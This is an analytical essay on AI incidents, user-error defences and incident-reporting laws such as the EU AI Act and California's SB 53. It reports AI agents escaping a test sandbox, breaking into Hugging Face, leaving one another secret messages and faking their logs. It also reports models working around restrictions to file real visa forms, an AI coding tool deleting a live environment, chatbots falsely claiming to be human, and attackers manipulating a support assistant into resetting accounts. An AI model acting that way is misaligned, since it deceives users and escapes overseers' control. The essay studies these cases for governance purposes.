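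Horwitz reports that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the passages on romantic conversations with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults.

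A more capable model would not have helped here, because one that followed the rules perfectly would still have been allowed to flirt with a child. Refusing to approve the rules would have helped. Stone's explanation implies that the specification was wrong and that Meta's real intention lay in its other policies. That may be so, but several departments had read and approved the text. The Sun Malaysia's *US senators demand Meta probe over AI chatbot policies for kids* reports Senator Josh Hawley's objection that Meta withdrew the rule only after somebody exposed it. Some evidence also suggests that the permissive approach went beyond one document. Aaj English's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports that, according to internal papers filed in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions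 after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

The rules do not show how often chatbots behaved this way with children. Horwitz documents the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had suffered a stroke and become confused, and who exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, and he died three days later.

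A truthful answer from the chatbot might well have prevented the harm in this case. Wongbandue had asked whether Billie was real, and his daughter thinks the truth would probably have deterred him. But Meta's rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be people or proposing to meet, so the false assurance was something the company had chosen not to forbid. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Horwitz found that the same chatbot was still suggesting dates in New York and claiming to be real.

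### Giving a chatbot authority over accounts

These chatbots could only talk, but in March 2026 Meta expanded an AI support assistant that could also act, for example by resetting a password. Meta (2026) advertised it as "a solution — not just a suggestion". People locked out of an account need help quickly, so there were good reasons to want such an assistant. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making recovery easier, and reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms.

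From about 17 April until early June, attackers took over Instagram accounts by getting the assistant to send password reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the accounts' owners. The accounts lacked two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Allmendinger and colleagues record that the victims included the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora.

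Meta said in its breach notice that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path" that failed to compare the address with the one on file. This is true only if "the tool" means the part that held the conversation, because the account recovery system as a whole let strangers get into other people's accounts, which nobody can have intended.

The missing check was a technical fault, and repairing it would have stopped these takeovers. A more accurate language model would have been a worse fix. It might have refused more of the attackers' requests, but the attackers could have kept rephrasing them. A rule in ordinary code that rejects unknown addresses works however the request is worded.

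Before any attack, Meta had decided to let a chatbot start password resets for people who had not yet proved their identity. It could have withheld that power until it had tested what happened when the addresses did not match, or sent those cases to an employee. In its March announcement, Meta kept people involved in what it called the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but gave the assistant the task of resetting passwords. The company knew of the general danger, because its annual report in January had warned investors about "errors, and other issues related to AI agents". After the attack, it disabled the chatbot and removed its means of resetting accounts.

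The attackers acted intentionally, so this incident doesn't fit well under a definition restricted to unintended harm. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta because it uses "deployer" broadly. But people trying to prevent similar incidents will learn more from Meta's decision than from the attackers' motives.

### Warnings, checking and low error rates

Companies commonly defend a chatbot by arguing that the customer should have checked its answer. Air Canada did so by pointing to the webpage with the correct information. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. His reasoning is persuasive when both sources belong to the same company. It applies less well to a general-purpose chatbot. A lawyer, for instance,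 can check that chatbot's answer against a court's own records.

A disclaimer is meant to give users a duty, in advance, to check a chatbot's answers. New York City's chatbot had one from the start, and the city strengthened it after the press reports. According to THE CITY (2024), the new version told users to always "double-check its information" and not to treat answers as legal advice. But the city had built the chatbot to advise business owners on city rules, and an owner who has to confirm every answer on another official site would save time by going to that site first.

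*Moffatt* doesn't settle whether such a warning protects a company. The decision mentions no disclaimer on Air Canada's chatbot, and Rivers rejected the airline's defence based on its contract terms because the airline had not supplied a copy. A clear warning might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on a chatbot, at least if the customer is an adult who saw and understood the warning. Wongbandue's chat began with a notice that messages came from AI and might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small letters under the chatbot's name, next to a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

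New York State requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, as Horwitz notes. Kentucky has gone further by suing the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In response to an earlier lawsuit, the company said it prominently tells users that its characters are not real. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky's complaint is about human-like design and inadequate safeguards for minors. A disclaimer does little to answer that complaint, because a child can know that a character is artificial and still come to harm.

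The remaining defence is that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes. This is worth considering because human agents also give wrong answers, and customers may be better off overall with a chatbot that makes fewer errors. A low error rate is also some evidence of reasonable care. Air Canada did not provide an error rate, so Rivers did not have to consider one.

The rarity of chatbot errors is a weak reason to refuse compensation. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year and one answer in 10,000 costs a customer about $650, roughly what the tribunal awarded Moffatt. The company would owe 100 customers about $65,000 in total, or less than seven cents per question. If it refuses to pay, each of those customers bears the loss, and most won't spend more than a year trying to recover the money.

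## Employees' use of AI tools and the defence of user error

Employees who use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot at work are in a weaker position than customers who rely on a company's chatbot, because customers never agreed to check its answers and checking is often part of an employee's job. If an employee's work contains a false statement, or confidential information leaks, the employer can say that the tool worked as usual and the employee misused it.

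Employees now commonly use AI at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their jobs every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of American workers use AI for work at least once a month. In an earlier Gallup survey, the most common uses were writing and editing (51% of users) and search or research (49%), tasks in which a false statement can easily enter a document unnoticed.

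Employers seem to have said too little about AI, given how much employees use it. In August, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. The second figure only hints at how many workers lack rules, because a plan for integrating AI is different from a rule about confidential files. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. This gives little sign that they now spend the saved time on checking, though mental effort is only a rough measure of checking.

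### Secrets typed into a prompt

In spring 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division let its staff use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, employees had given it confidential material three times. One pasted in source code to find a bug, another asked it to improve code that identified faulty equipment, and a third asked it to turn a record of an internal meeting into minutes. ChatGPT presumably did what they asked. But the material was now on OpenAI's servers, and at the time OpenAI could use conversations to train its models unless the user opted out. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, and in May it banned generative AI tools on company devices.

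A later case affected people outside the organisation. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The state government disclosed in October that the spreadsheet contained personal details, including some health information, of up to 3,000 people who had applied to a programme for flood-prone homes. The government said it had no evidence that anyone had made the data public, and that the agency had not authorised the tool.

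"User error" fits the contractor's case better than that of Samsung's engineers, because Samsung had just allowed ChatGPT and the agency had not. Still, both employers could have made the mistake less likely by blocking uploads of sensitive files, or by buying a version of the tool whose supplier promised not to train on their data.

It is debatable whether these leaks are AI incidents. Atherton and McGregor exclude stories in which AI only receives the data, and an engineer who pasted code into an ordinary website would have leaked it in much the same way. However, the engineers shared the code because an AI tool could repair it, and in their guide Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to look for disclosure of private information when assessing chatbot cases. The OECD's definition fits more easily, at least in New South Wales, because it covers harm from the "use" of an AI system and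 includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### Court filings that cite invented cases

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them to judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel's answer in 2023 that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. It is much harder to blame the software for what both lawyers did later, when they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court could not find them.

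Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about five decisions a day between those dates, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

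Hicks notes that most of these decisions involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of employees' mistakes. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

Charlotin also records filings that misdescribe real cases, an error that is harder to spot than an invented case. His entry for a British immigration ruling of November 2025 lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed the four misrepresentations.

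On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion containing errors in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that lawyers at an opposing firm discovered the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, then wrote to the judge that some were AI hallucinations, that the firm's AI policies "were not followed", and that its separate review of citations had missed them.

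Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related papers. Some fix quotations that do not appear in the cited cases, and others fix ordinary human slips. The firm had two compulsory training modules on AI and a manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Somebody broke those rules, and a later check failed to catch the errors. The firm admits both failures in the letter, so the letter is only partly a defence of user error.

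### What a 2% error rate does to a brief

If each of the 30 citations in a brief independently has a 2% chance of being invented, the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The brief therefore has about a 45% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

A quick check can be falsely reassuring. A lawyer who looks up five of the citations will find all five genuine about 90% of the time. If exactly one citation in the brief is invented, a random check of five has only a one-in-six chance of including it.

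Now suppose a firm files 500 such briefs a year:

| Checking | Citations still invented | Briefs with at least one | Briefs affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 45% | About 227 |
| One check that catches 90% of inventions | 0.2% | 5.8% | About 29 |
| Two independent checks, each catching 90% | 0.02% | 0.6% | About 3 |

Even if every lawyer at a firm did fairly well and caught nine in ten fabrications, the firm would still file a defective brief every couple of weeks. Only the firm can arrange a second check, and the figure in the last row depends on the second reviewer not simply trusting the first. That independence is doubtful if both believe the software is usually right, because of automation bias.

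The 2% figure is invented, and real errors probably cluster. If a lawyer has AI draft a whole argument, one brief may contain several bad citations, so fewer briefs would contain errors but those briefs would contain more of them. Specialist tools don't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before they answer. Those rates apply to the systems tested then and are not per citation.

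Software can now do part of the checking. Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, offers free tools that compare citations with court records, and Charlotin has built an automated checker. Somebody still has to read the cases to see whether they support the argument. At ten minutes each, 30 citations take five hours, which uses up much of the time AI saves. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, some of which may have come from skipping checks.

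### A consultancy report and a football match

Deloitte Australia charged the federal government about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said the recommendations had not changed.

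A consultant at Deloitte presumably failed to check those references, but so did everyone who reviewed the report before publication, and the government then accepted it. The refund suggests that Deloitte and its client treated the errors as a defect in the firm's work, regardless of who typed the prompt. That seems right, because the government had paid the firm to review the report as well as draft it.

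West Midlands Police made a similar mistake, with worse consequences for its leader. In autumn 2025 the force supported a ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham. Its intelligence included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the false information about the match had come from Copilot. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that week.

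Blame often falls on the worker closest to the error, but here it reached the force's leadership, partly because inspectors found several other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. Those findings also complicate the AI Incident Database's but-for test. The authorities might well have excluded the fans even without the imaginary match, in which case Copilot contributed to a misleading file but not to the ban.

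Another British officer got what they asked for from Copilot. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on an assault case in which the investigating officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked Copilot for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement, to secure the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place, but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, and the force removed the officer from frontline duty. Because the fault lay in the request, a more accurate model would not have helped.

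### The Amazon Web Services outage

In all these cases a person could have stopped the output before it did harm, but an AI agent may act before anyone has checked its output.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in December 2025. GeekWire reports that four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as a human operator, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though this was normally required. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

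Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It also said any developer tool or manual change could have led to the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and told GeekWire that the other event took place elsewhere in the company.

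Amazon and the employees agree that an AI tool was in use and that the access was too broad or too loosely controlled. Amazon is also right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But the access only made the deletion possible, and according to the employees, Kiro selected it. An engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live system to repair it. Amazon has given no evidence on whether Kiro is more likely than its engineers to do so.

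Ezell and colleagues would count both the access and the choice as possible causes. Their framework lists excessive tool access among the conditions that lead to agent incidents, and treats flawed decisions by the agent separately. They also want companies to keep activity logs for investigators. At AWS, such logs should show whether Kiro asked for authorisation and whether anyone gave it.

"User error" is an odd name for a misconfigured role, since the engineer who used Kiro may not have set the permissions. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. That is sensible, but it is a change to the organisation's rules, and Amazon could have made it before the outage.

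A similar argument followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon acknowledged that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. The deletion might have corrected a hasty first guess, but it is hard to see how wrong advice from an AI tool can be unrelated to AI. Only the engineer's trust in the tool was user error. The wiki was also out of date, the tool repeated its outdated information, and Amazon's systems failed to contain the mistake.

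### How far the defence of user error goes

The defence is strongest where the worker has a professional duty to check. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and would have no excuse if a careless trainee had invented the cases. Courts have mostly applied the same rule to AI. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings by a California lawyer in an insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. This is a good rule for courts because it gives the person who can most easily check a reason to do so, and because the judge doesn't need to find out why the model went wrong.

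Warnings also make a lapse harder to excuse. In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, but few could say so now. Still, Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. An employer can therefore foresee that some of its staff will ignore the warnings, much as a carmaker has to plan for drivers who stop watching the road.

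Employers can also point out that other people use the same tool without trouble. A low error rate weakens this argument, because many careless users will avoid trouble too. If 100 lawyers each file a letter with five unchecked citations, and 2% of citations are invented, about 90 of them will have no invented citation despite being no more careful than the other ten.

The usual excuses for workers don't fit every case either. A lack of rules does not explain what happened at Sullivan & Cromwell. An emergency motion leaves little time for checking, but a firm that regularly files such motions can plan for that. Excessive permissions mattered at AWS but were irrelevant in the case of the officer who wanted a tear-jerking statement.

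To decide whether an error was a failure of judgement, it helps to ask whether a competent person in the same position would have acted differently. Most lawyers would have looked up the cases cited in *Mata* once the other side said they did not exist, so "user error" is a fair description there, as it is for the officer. At AWS, the answer depends on what Kiro showed the engineer and who had set the role. If the engineer had no reason to suspect that the role was so broad, replacing that engineer with another would have achieved little.

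Even a real user error rarely settles who should compensate the victim. Killoran and Park describe how liability law already holds developers responsible for defective products, organisations that deploy AI for negligence, and users for contributory negligence. Contributory negligence mainly concerns people whose carelessness adds to their own loss. The people harmed here were mostly clients, opponents in court and applicants for flood assistance, who had not used the tool. Many legal systems also make employers liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, so blaming the employee may protect the employer's reputation more than its finances.

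### How incident records classify these events

The AI Incident Database includes events even when they involve user error. Its *Incident 1558* names Sullivan & Cromwell and Dietderich as deployers, and lists the court, the opposing law firm and the court-appointed liquidators among those harmed. Atherton and McGregor give fabricated authority in a court filing as an example of an AI "failure", their term for output contrary to the intended task or to reasonable expectations. The record therefore includes both the lawyers' responsibility and the software's failure. The entry names no AI company. Sullivan & Cromwell advises OpenAI, but under the guide, editors should not infer which model a law firm used from its client list.

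The AWS outage is a more doubtful entry. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), whose text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, classifies it as an AI incident because a "malfunction" disrupted critical infrastructure. Neither Amazon nor its employees established that Kiro malfunctioned, and it may have worked as designed with permissions it should not have had. The entry could have cited "use" instead, but the outage would still need to have caused harm, and a spending tracker in one region is a poor example of critical infrastructure. Under Atherton and McGregor's rule on routine outages, Amazon's statement that no customer enquired is a better reason to exclude the case than its claim of user error.

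## Whether harm must have happened before an incident is reported

Perhaps nobody suffered from the AWS outage, but any company that lets AI agents change live systems could learn from it. Such lessons are the main reason for reporting dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts some as incidents. The difference matters little in a public archive, which can keep both kinds under separate labels, but in a reporting law it can determine whether a company has to report a near miss.

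### Close calls in aviation and on the railways

Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that they occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. It also cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had NASA run the system because NASA has no power over them. The reports do not identify the people who send them, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can therefore report it with little risk of punishment.

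American railways got a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A reporting system for AI could easily have the same trouble attracting and keeping participants, because AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

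The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it would overwhelm whoever has to read the reports. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports of harm a year, and near misses are 300 times as common. If companies reported all of them, the regulator would receive another 15,000 reports. Reading them at two hours each would take 30,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 17 people. Many might be ordinary product complaints.

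A stricter threshold reduces the reporting load, but it also gives companies a way to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Other industries commonly require reports of severe harm but make reports of near misses voluntary. This is a sensible compromise where people trust the reporting system enough to use it, as pilots do.

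### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Many systems that sort job applicants or monitor students during exams count as high-risk. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, the definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning" of such a system that causes one of four kinds of harm, whether "directly or indirectly". Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines, which depend on the harm:

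| Harm | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person, or serious harm to health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

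The definition covers an "incident" as well as a "malfunctioning", so it seems to include cases where the system worked as designed. The word "indirectly", which the OECD's definition also uses, helps to cover software that only advises. Harm to fundamental rights doesn't have to be "serious", unlike harm to health or property. An employer that used AI to rank people by career gaps could therefore cause a serious incident if the ranking broke EU equality law.

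Even a work schedule might count as a reportable incident. Jannette Navarro, a Starbucks barista, had five hours between two of her shifts, whereas EU law generally guarantees workers 11 hours' rest a day. However, software that only matches shifts to customer demand probably doesn't count as high-risk.

Near misses do not qualify as reportable incidents. If an engineer finds a dangerous bug before launch, the developer has nothing to report. This exclusion fits awkwardly with the first aim in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is to create "an early warning system" for harmful patterns. A report of an injury may warn the authorities in time to protect other people, but not the person already injured.

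The duty probably does not yet apply to most hiring and exam software. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules for such uses until December 2027. Those rules are also not among the parts of the Act that, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, took effect on 2 August 2026.

Enforcement did start in August against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, as *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, explains. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, which TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives as five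 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers only "frontier" developers, which train their models with enormous computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds:

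1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

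*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can require a report before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the amended version adopts California's definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, add that Illinois has essentially the same definition, and that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the beginning of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

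None of these state laws requires a technical fault. A stolen model might work exactly as its developer intended while helping the thief injure somebody. But the laws cover almost none of the harm in the earlier cases, because losing a job interview or a course credit is not a bodily injury. If a screener rejected every applicant over 40 in California, its developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, even if that developer were a frontier company. Discrimination law might still apply, but it depends on someone noticing the pattern and complaining.

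### Agents that left their tests

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the safety filters that normally block this and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's answers. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The San Francisco news site Mission Local adds that about 700 agents took part, and that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

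Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, including a group in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another, milder one, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

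### Technical fault, governance failure or model misconduct

A misconfigured test environment has a technical fault, since it was supposed to be offline and was not. The fault can also result from a governance failure, because a company could reasonably be expected to check the connection before testing a model's hacking skills. Either a correct configuration or a proper check would have prevented the break-ins.

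In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had been misaligned, meaning they did not behave as it intended. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. This conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic's tests had also given the models false information by describing the targets as simulated. If an employer told a human security tester the same thing, most people would blame the employer at least as much as the tester.

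Anthropic's report on the visa forms and similar events, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), found that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Although the explanation concerned the model, the immediate remedy was organisational, which makes sense because a company can disconnect a test much faster than it can retrain a model.

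OpenAI's case is different because its agents escaped the sandbox, according to OpenAI's report on the breach, by exploiting a software flaw. Fixing the flaw would have blocked that route, and a model that accepted the limits of the test would not have looked for a way out. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have built a stronger sandbox or stopped the test earlier.

The outside investigation did not answer that question. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to material covering 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. According to Mission Local, the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised their report but said it barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". The report gives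 anyone classifying the breach plenty of evidence about the models but little about the company's decisions.

### Why California received no mandatory report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena had gone through its conditions in July:

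- **Deception of the developer.** The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** This was arguably true, because the test was meant to measure hacking on a set task and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk, and the breach was a long way from mass injury.

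After Snow had spoken, the outside investigators published their finding that agents had faked parts of their logs. This makes deception easier to establish but doesn't change the third condition, so California's answer may well have been right as a reading of the law.

But Arnold and Llerena point out a practical flaw in the definition. A company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or how much risk the deception implies, until someone has investigated. Under SB 53, the company needs those answers to know whether it must report, although one purpose of reporting is to obtain them. Even a mandatory report would require little more than the date and a short summary.

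The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is fair, since a stolen laptop at OpenAI should not concern the state's emergency planners, but an attack on another company by a developer's own agents is much closer to the law's subject. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's light approach, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave more room for experiment than rigid technical requirements would. That is a better argument against licensing models than against asking for a few more reports. After the breach, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

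### Whether EU law applied

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians reach a different answer for Europe. They hold that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that the breach was reportable, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They note that the Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which supports a duty to report, but the guidelines aren't binding.

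Whether the Act covers models still being tested is also disputed. TNW points out that the duty begins once a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal one it had never released. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes testing from the Act, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), as OpenAI has, recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. None of these arguments depends on whether anything malfunctioned.

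OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face, but companies can also report events they are not obliged to report. According to Constantin, citing Euronews, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

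OpenAI's other reports to the EU do not follow an obvious rule. It filed one after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. But a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also says the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

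### The US government's moves in October 2026

In October, the US government began to build its own process. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

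Hoefer explains that the agencies' guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the controls that limit its task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

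This definition fits both the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms much better than SB 53 does. It requires neither harm nor broken software. But it covers only what an agent does to its controls, so it would miss a hiring tool that discriminates while staying within them. It might also miss the AWS outage, since Kiro apparently used permissions that the engineer's role already had.

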